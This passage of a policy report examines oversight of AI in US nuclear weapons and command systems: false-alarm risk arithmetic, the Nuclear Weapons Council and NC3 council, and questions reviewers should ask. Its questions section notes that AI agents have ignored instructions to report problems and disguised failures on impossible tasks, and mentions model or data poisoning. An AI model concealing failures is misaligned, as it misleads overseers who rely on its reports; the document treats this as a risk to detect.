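A podcast by a pro-deterrence group, the National Institute for Deterrence Studies' *AI in NC3*, discusses a proposal to assess AI in nuclear command with a model like the one used for civilian nuclear power. Reactor engineers estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. For false warnings, the calculation might be:

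*R* = *F* × *m* × *a*

*F* is the number of false alarms a year, *m* is the chance that officers miss the error, and *a* is the chance that a leader then orders a launch. If *F* is 0.1 and *m* and *a* are each 1 per cent, their product, *R*, is one in 100,000 a year. Reactor engineers have long records of failed pumps and valves, but there is no comparable record of Presidents' decisions. If *m* and *a* could each be ten times higher or lower, *R* could be anywhere from one in 10 million to one in 1,000.

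The formula is more useful for comparing two systems. If AI doesn't change how a leader responds to a warning, *a* is the same for both and drops out of the comparison.

| System | False alarms a year | Chance that officers miss one | False alarms reaching a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.1 | 1% | One in 1,000 years |
| With AI, officers equally alert | 0.05 | 1% | One in 2,000 years |
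| With AI, officers less alert | 0.05 | 3% | One in about 670 years |

In the last case, the AI halves the number of false alarms but still makes the system more dangerous. Long's judgement that AI adds only a modest risk of false alarms concerns the first column of figures, but the second column matters just as much. The drills with tired operators proposed in the 2025 memo could measure the figures in the second column. Testers would need about 800 drills with the AI and 800 without to have a good chance of telling a 1 per cent miss rate from a 3 per cent one. Simulators and many crews could make that many drills possible.

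Without such figures, a decision body can still use a ranking to start with the safest uses, learn from them, and demand more evidence as the risk rises. It can also question any proposal to test a riskier use less thoroughly than a safer one was tested. But a ranking can't show which uses are too dangerous to approve, because all the uses on the list may be too dangerous, or all may be acceptable.

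Ranking uses of AI individually cannot show how much risk many small uses create together. Suppose 50 low-risk tools each have a one in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to a serious accident, while one high-risk tool has a one in 1,000 chance. If the risks are independent, the 50 tools together have about a one in 200 chance, five times that of the high-risk tool. A body that approves tools one at a time should therefore keep a register of them all, including those it considered too minor to review.

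## What the Nuclear Weapons Council and similar bodies would need to know

A register of AI tools helps only if somebody with authority reads it and can tell a sound safety argument from a weak one. The Nuclear Weapons Council holds much of that authority for American warheads and the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them. Congress assigned the Council's seats to the holders of particular offices, none of which requires knowledge of AI.

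### The Council's members and powers

The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Council* section lists six members:

- the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees weapons buying and normally chairs the Council;
- the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior military officer;
- the Energy Department's Under Secretary for Nuclear Security, who also runs NNSA;
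- the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who is the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy;
- the commander of STRATCOM.

NNSA's head chairs the Council when most members agree that a matter mainly concerns the Energy Department. The Council must meet at least once every three months, and the chair should, where possible, send out the papers a week ahead. If each quarterly meeting lasted three hours, members would have 12 hours a year for 14 statutory duties, or about 50 minutes for each. They can't examine a model themselves in that time, so they depend on their staff and on knowing what to ask.

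Several of the Nuclear Weapons Council's duties are directly relevant to AI. Members evaluate the safety, security and control of existing and proposed weapons, and approve changes. They oversee approval of trade-offs between design, performance and cost. They also work with the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which reviews military requirements, to set the performance that a warhead or weapon system must achieve. They could therefore require engineers to rerun every important surrogate result in the full physics code, or tell NNSA to prioritise an experiment that would validate a model.

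Congress strengthened these powers in December 2025. Members previously had to "consider" safety issues, but now they evaluate them and approve adjustments. Their annual budget review, which used to cover only NNSA, now also covers the armed forces' nuclear programmes, so the Council can ask about the Sentinel missile's software as well as its warhead. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*, describes the wider review as more authority to monitor the delivery systems.

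The same law deleted the section's only requirement for technical experience. Under an earlier text of the U.S. Code, if the post of staff director stayed empty for more than six months, the Energy Secretary had to appoint an acting director with "substantial technical and policy experience" of nuclear weapons programmes. The permanent staff director is the Assistant Secretary of Defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence. Robert Kadlec, whom the Senate confirmed in December 2025, came to the post as a health and biosecurity expert. His field also deals with rare and severe risks, but the Council's staff will have to find knowledge of AI elsewhere.

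Congress can follow some of the Council's work. By 1 February and 1 August each year, the Council must tell the defence committees when it met, who attended, what it decided, and which options it considered. It must also send them any analysis it makes of laboratory or factory problems that significantly affect confidence in a weapon. If the Council found that a surrogate model had wrongly predicted how a warhead would age, Congress should hear about it, but nobody would have to report an error that the Council never analysed.

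A member who disagrees with a budget assessment must explain why in writing, and the explanation goes to Congress. No such rule applies to safety decisions. Officials may not punish a member for giving a professional opinion, but a member who thought an AI model unsafe would have to find their own way to record the objection.

### How Congress has changed the Council

The Council had three members when Congress created it in 1986, including the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. Congress replaced that director with the acquisition under secretary in 1992, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. It added the policy under secretary in 2004 and the STRATCOM commander in 2006. The acquisition under secretary was also responsible for technology until 2018, when the Pentagon split the job in two and Congress gave the new research and engineering under secretary a separate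 seat.

In January 2013, Congress also gave the Council the duty of coordinating and overseeing NC3 systems, then removed that duty that December.

In 2019 Congress required four budget and cost officials to attend the Council's meetings as advisers. Two come from NNSA, one from the Pentagon, and one is the director of the White House budget office. They also attend the Standing and Safety Committee, which works under the Council. The chair can exclude an adviser from a particular meeting because of secrecy or an urgent problem, but must make that decision personally. Congress evidently wanted members to hear about costs from officials responsible for tracking them, but it has made no similar arrangement for AI.

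### Who oversees NC3

In a 2013 law, Congress moved responsibility for NC3 from the Nuclear Weapons Council to a new body, the Council on Oversight of the National Leadership Command, Control, and Communications System, described in the U.S. Code section of the same name. Four officials sit on both councils: the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the STRATCOM commander, and the under secretaries for acquisition and policy. The NC3 council also includes the director of the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's chief information officer and the director of the White House Military Office.

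The under secretary for research and engineering, who is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, isn't on that list, although the Defense Secretary can add other officials. The under secretary is therefore guaranteed a seat in discussions of warheads but not in discussions of the classifier that might report an attack.

The NC3 council reviews performance, weaknesses, system design and spending, and its reviews include the system that combines warning data. Congress also requires the Pentagon to notify it and wait a year before paying for any change that would give leaders less warning of a missile attack. This rule covers the amount of warning time but not the accuracy of the warning, so AI software that delayed a warning by a minute might trigger it, whereas software that delivered the same warning a minute sooner with twice as many false alarms would not.

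The council's annual check of the warning system has the same gap, because Congress didn't require it to cover the false-alarm rate. Members must decide whether the system was available when needed, could survive an attack and could keep working afterwards. The council could examine the false-alarm rate in its performance reviews. Its duty to send Congress a yearly report ended in January 2021, and it now reports when it chooses, except for some required notices, such as those about delayed programmes.

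Day-to-day responsibility is also divided. In 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made STRATCOM's commander the single operational commander for NC3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). ExecutiveGov reported that the under secretary for acquisition would manage purchases and resources. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, conclude that this only partly fixed the unclear and divided responsibilities.

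The December 2025 law may have made the division of duties between the two councils less clear. The Nuclear Weapons Council now oversees the "nuclear deterrence activities" of the Pentagon and NNSA, a phrase broad enough to include NC3. But the NC3 council still has its own duties. If software reported which missiles were ready to launch, each council could reasonably assume the other had checked the software. They could prevent this by recording in a shared register which of them is responsible for each tool.

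### The proposal to add two technology offices

The Federation of American Scientists wants two Pentagon organisations to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, either as full members or on a subcommittee. One is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military research. The other is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for AI testing and assurance across the department. The argument has four premises:

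1. AI is spreading through stewardship, modernisation and NC3, so the Council must be able to judge its risks.
2. The Council lacks members who specialise in AI.
3. DARPA understands how to attack AI systems and CDAO understands how to test them, so together they would fill the gap.
4. If they took part in the Council's work, members would consider AI's risks early, alongside the usual questions about nuclear weapons.

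The first premise is right about warheads and delivery systems but much weaker for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes the uses of most concern in the memo. The proposal names the wrong body for reviewing warning software, because the NC3 council would handle plans for it, and a DARPA official on the Nuclear Weapons Council might never see them.

The second premise is only partly true. The under secretary for research and engineering, who leads DARPA, has been a member of the Council since 2018. On 14 August 2025 the Deputy Defense Secretary put CDAO under the same official (CDAO, 2025). The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes DARPA, CDAO and several other offices as a single group led by the under secretary, Emil Michael. Both organisations therefore have a superior on the Council, who can ask their specialists to prepare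 him for a meeting. He may not do so, as he is also responsible for every other military technology. Even if he does, a specialist who has tested a model will notice problems that a summary leaves out.

DARPA and CDAO have relevant skills, as the third premise assumes, but CDAO also has a conflict of roles. The Pentagon moved the office to speed up the use of AI and become an "AI-first enterprise", in the words of CDAO's announcement. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary sent senior leaders a strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). A CDAO official would have to tell the Council when to delay a tool that the official's own superiors wanted in service. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would widen the office's role further by having its head lead both the adoption of AI and preparations for far more advanced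 systems.

Full membership for the two offices would give the Council more people with an incentive to finish on time. Michael and two of his subordinates would hold three of eight seats, where he now holds one of six. People who introduce AI do see more of its failures than anyone else, and have good reason to avoid a disaster. Every programme official also wants to finish on time, including the Council's chair and NNSA's head. But both points are reasons to bring in someone with different incentives.

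Votes may not matter much, since Congress specified a majority vote only for choosing the chair. The greater danger is that other members would mistake agreement among the three for the judgement of three independent experts. Michael also made the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, so he would be a party to any dispute over whether to trust that company's models.

The fourth premise, that taking part would get AI's risks considered early, depends on the form of participation. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the Council can create or abolish subcommittees without new legislation. Adding a full member requires an act of Congress, and there is little sign of one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026) lists no change to the Council's membership among the main nuclear provisions in the Senate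 committee's draft. One provision would authorise two new shorter-range nuclear weapons, which would give the existing members more to review.

### Members, advisers or outside reviewers

The Council could get advice on AI in several ways, which differ mainly in who the adviser answers to and how much time the adviser has.

| Arrangement | What it takes | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
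| Full membership for DARPA and CDAO | An act of Congress | Equal standing in every decision | Both answer to a present member who is responsible for adopting AI faster |
| Advisers who attend meetings | An invitation, or an act of Congress to guarantee attendance | Can object before members decide | No part in the decision, and little time to study the evidence |
| Technical subcommittee | A decision by the Council | Weeks to examine tests and data | The Council can ignore or abolish it |
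| Independent outside review | Funding, clearances and access to records | No stake in the programme | Slow, and out of date when the model changes |

The 2019 rule on cost officials is a good precedent for guaranteeing advisers a place at meetings. The obvious candidate is the director of the Pentagon's independent test office, even though the office has lost most of its civilian posts. The director could tell members when nobody had tested a model in realistic conditions, even if every programme official in the room wanted to proceed.

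Outside reviewers are better suited to questions of method than to decisions about one model. The 2009 National Academies committee found that the weapons laboratories had no shared definition of the uncertainty in their safety ratios, a problem that people inside each laboratory had little reason to notice. That finding remained useful after the laboratories replaced their computers, but a year-long review of a single frontier model might not come out until after the company had retired the model.

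The best arrangement is probably a small technical subcommittee, with the test director as an adviser to the full Council and an outside review of methods every few years. DARPA and CDAO specialists should serve on the subcommittee, where their knowledge would be most useful, but someone outside their chain of command should lead it. Members should be able to attach written objections to any recommendation, and the Council could then mention those objections in its twice-yearly update to Congress.

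Programme managers would object that another committee would cause delays. To limit delays, the Council could restrict the subcommittee to tools that can affect a weapon's safety, its reliability or the advice given to leaders, and set a 30-day deadline for each review. If the subcommittee misses the deadline, the matter should go to the full Council as unresolved, because treating a missed deadline as approval would reward anyone who delivered the evidence late.

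NNSA's new five-year weapons programme needs attention first. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the agency to use "tailored risk-acceptance processes" and to set up a separate advisory board on requirements. Adapting the process to the weapon is reasonable, since a reused and well-tested part needs less scrutiny than a new one. But designers working to a short deadline will settle important questions early, possibly with AI. If the subcommittee first saw the design after two years, changing it would be expensive, so one of its members should join the advisory board from the start.

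### Questions members should ask

Judging the risks in this arsenal requires knowledge of six subjects, and asking one question on each would expose many weak proposals. Members need to recognise a good answer, but they don't have to become statisticians or programmers.

On rare failures, a member could ask how many realistic, independent trials this exact version has been through and how many it failed. A good answer gives both numbers, counting failures that engineers have since repaired, along with the highest failure rate that testers can't rule out and the physical barriers that cover the remaining risk. By the rule of three, testers can't rule out a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean trials. One failure raises that limit to 4.7 in 10,000, and two raise it to 6.3. A contractor who repairs two faults and then reports a clean record without rerunning the trials understates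 the limit by more than half.

A member assessing a surrogate model of a warhead should ask what the model predicted before the last experiment and what happened. The laboratory should produce a dated prediction with a range, the measured result, and separate figures for the surrogate's error and the physics code's error. It should also say how far the proposed design is from anything tested. A series of predictions is far more useful than a single one. If a laboratory makes 20 predictions with ranges that should each be right 90 per cent of the time, about 18 results should fall inside them. If the ranges were that reliable and the errors independent, 14 or fewer results would fall inside only about 1 per cent of the time, so a member who saw that record should conclude that the laboratory was overconfident.

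In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, the useful question is how often the people checking the system reject a wrong answer and how often they reject a right one. Both rates matter because a crew that rejected everything would catch every mistake but be useless. If 10 of 1,000 assessments were wrong, a crew might catch 9 of the errors but also reject a fifth of the 990 correct answers. Only 9 of its 207 objections would then be justified, and commanders would soon learn to overrule it. A good answer gives both rates from drills at realistic speed, together with the same crew's results without AI.

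On security, members could ask, "If somebody had altered this model or its data last year, how would we know?" The programme should be able to name everyone who could have changed either. It should also hold a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, which is a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone edited the file. An office outside the programme should keep a copy of that code. A fingerprint can't reveal data that was poisoned before approval, so a good answer also describes how engineers checked where the data came from and compared the model with an independent source. The answer should also give the date of the last attack test and the AI model the testers used, because a network that resisted the best model in April 2026 might not have resisted those available by December.

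The most revealing question about an agent is what it does when its task is impossible. Telling the Council that the agent has instructions to report problems isn't enough, because agents have ignored such instructions. A good answer includes results from tests with deliberately impossible tasks, a list of actions that the operating system prevents, and the findings of a person who read a random sample of records. If an agent disguised its failure in 6 of 200 such tests, or 3 per cent, a laboratory that unknowingly gave it 40 impossible tasks a year could expect about one disguised failure a year. Members should ask which later check would catch it.

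The last question is what would stop working if a supplier's contract ended tomorrow. NNSA had to answer this when it lost access to Anthropic's models. A good answer lists the affected work, the model weights and software the laboratory may keep, and the people at the company who can see the laboratory's data. It also gives the time needed to test a replacement. If testing takes four months and the contract requires only one month's notice, engineers could be without an approved model for three months unless a second one is ready.

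The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to put DARPA and CDAO on the Council would add some of the expertise these questions require, but members would still lack much of what they need to know. The two offices could help most with security, agents and the design of tests. Validating a warhead surrogate needs weapon designers, who work at the laboratories. Measuring how crews respond needs specialists who have run drills with them, and the contract question needs lawyers and procurement staff.

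Members could check their readiness with past cases. Their staff might present ten short proposals, four with a flaw that reviewers later found, and see which ones the members would have approved. The exercise would take an afternoon and show which subjects members needed help with before a real decision depended on those subjects.

### Where the expertise is now

According to the Federation of American Scientists, NNSA already leads part of the government's safety testing of frontier models, with a focus on nuclear and radiological risk. The main worry in such testing is that a model could help somebody make a weapon, whereas a laboratory that wants to use the model needs its answers to be correct. A model that gave confident but wrong answers about how a warhead works would raise little concern in the safety testing, but would be dangerous for the laboratory to rely on.

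Testing an AI model's reliability in weapons work and testing its potential for misuse both require cleared staff who know the right answers, so NNSA could have the same people score the same output for both. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill that would direct NNSA to set up a nuclear evaluation programme for AI, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). Its sponsors could require the programme to measure reliability as well as the danger of misuse.

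The AI Futures Steering Committee is a second possible source for the Pentagon. Congress told the department to set it up by 1 April 2026 to plan for AI more advanced than any existing system. The committee must propose how to evaluate and govern such systems, examine their effect on commanders, and consider how people could override them. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Defense Secretary to stress that the committee was important for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

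The table shows which officials Congress named to each body. The Defense Secretary can add others to the NC3 council and the steering committee.

| Official | Nuclear Weapons Council | NC3 council | AI Futures Steering Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Member | Member | Co-chair |
| Acquisition under secretary | Chair | Member | Member |
| Research and engineering under secretary | Member | – | Member |
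| Policy under secretary | Member | Member | – |
| STRATCOM commander | Member | Member | – |
| Head of NNSA | Member | – | – |
| Head of CDAO | – | – | Member |
| Director of the National Security Agency | – | Member | – |

The Vice Chairman and the acquisition under secretary sit on all three bodies, so their staffs are the best place to start if the Pentagon can train only a few people thoroughly. The two officials closest to the weapons, STRATCOM's commander and NNSA's head, have no guaranteed place on the steering committee. The Defense Secretary could easily add the commander, but NNSA belongs to another department, so its experts might have to take part by invitation. Without people from STRATCOM and NNSA, the committee could write rules that are sensible for future general-purpose models but don't fit a warhead surrogate or a missile classifier.

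Records of past failures would help all three bodies. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence act would create a programme to report and analyse AI faults across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The same draft would speed up the approval of new models. If both measures became law, the fault reports could show whether faster approval was causing more failures. For that, offices would also need to record how much they used each model, because a simple count would not distinguish ten faults in 1,000 uses from ten in a million.

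STRATCOM is also creating an NC3 Innovation Alliance and inviting companies, universities and other research organisations to join, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. This could give the command early access to people who understand new models. Companies in the alliance will want to sell their products, so STRATCOM should use other specialists to judge those products. University researchers without a contract at stake could do some of that work if the command helped them obtain clearances.

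Training has to overcome a lack of interest as well as a lack of knowledge. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, recalls that people in nuclear policy tended to ask why they needed to discuss AI at all when they had many other problems. They were concerned with matters such as how many weapons the country needed and how to deal with delayed programmes. Teaching AI through those problems would probably work better than a general lecture. An official worried about Sentinel's schedule, for example, has a reason to learn how an AI coding error could restart certification.

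Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI are the most prone to automation bias, so courses should make officials practise finding mistakes, and instructors should test them again a few months later. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Senate committee's draft would add workforce development to a regular report on the nuclear weapons enterprise. That report could include the number of reviewers who can assess a learned model, which would be more useful than the number of people who have attended a course.

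### Comparable bodies in other countries

Other nuclear-armed states divide this work differently. France's president chairs a nuclear armaments council that includes the prime minister, the heads of the armed forces and weapons procurement, and the director of the organisation that designs the warheads. Pakistan's National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, relies on a permanent secretariat that also manages the arsenal. India has a political council under its prime minister and an executive council under the national security adviser. China's Central Military Commission controls its nuclear forces. In Russia, the state company Rosatom makes warheads for the defence ministry.

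Putting the head of government in charge can settle disputes between departments quickly, but it can also make it harder for a technical specialist to object, particularly if the same organisation manages the weapons and advises on their safety. There is little public information about how any of these bodies assesses AI. China, Russia and the United States all submitted views on autonomous weapons for a UN report in 2024, and Cortino and Murphy see common ground in the three countries' concerns. But those statements concern national policy, and a government can support human control without having anyone who can test whether its officers still exercise it.

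The same six questions would be useful everywhere, though their urgency varies by country. Pakistani officials might have less than a minute to assess an incoming missile, so they most need to know whether a crew could reject a false warning in that time. Validation may matter more for Britain, which has only one type of warhead in service, so an undetected bias in a surrogate model could affect every weapon in its arsenal.
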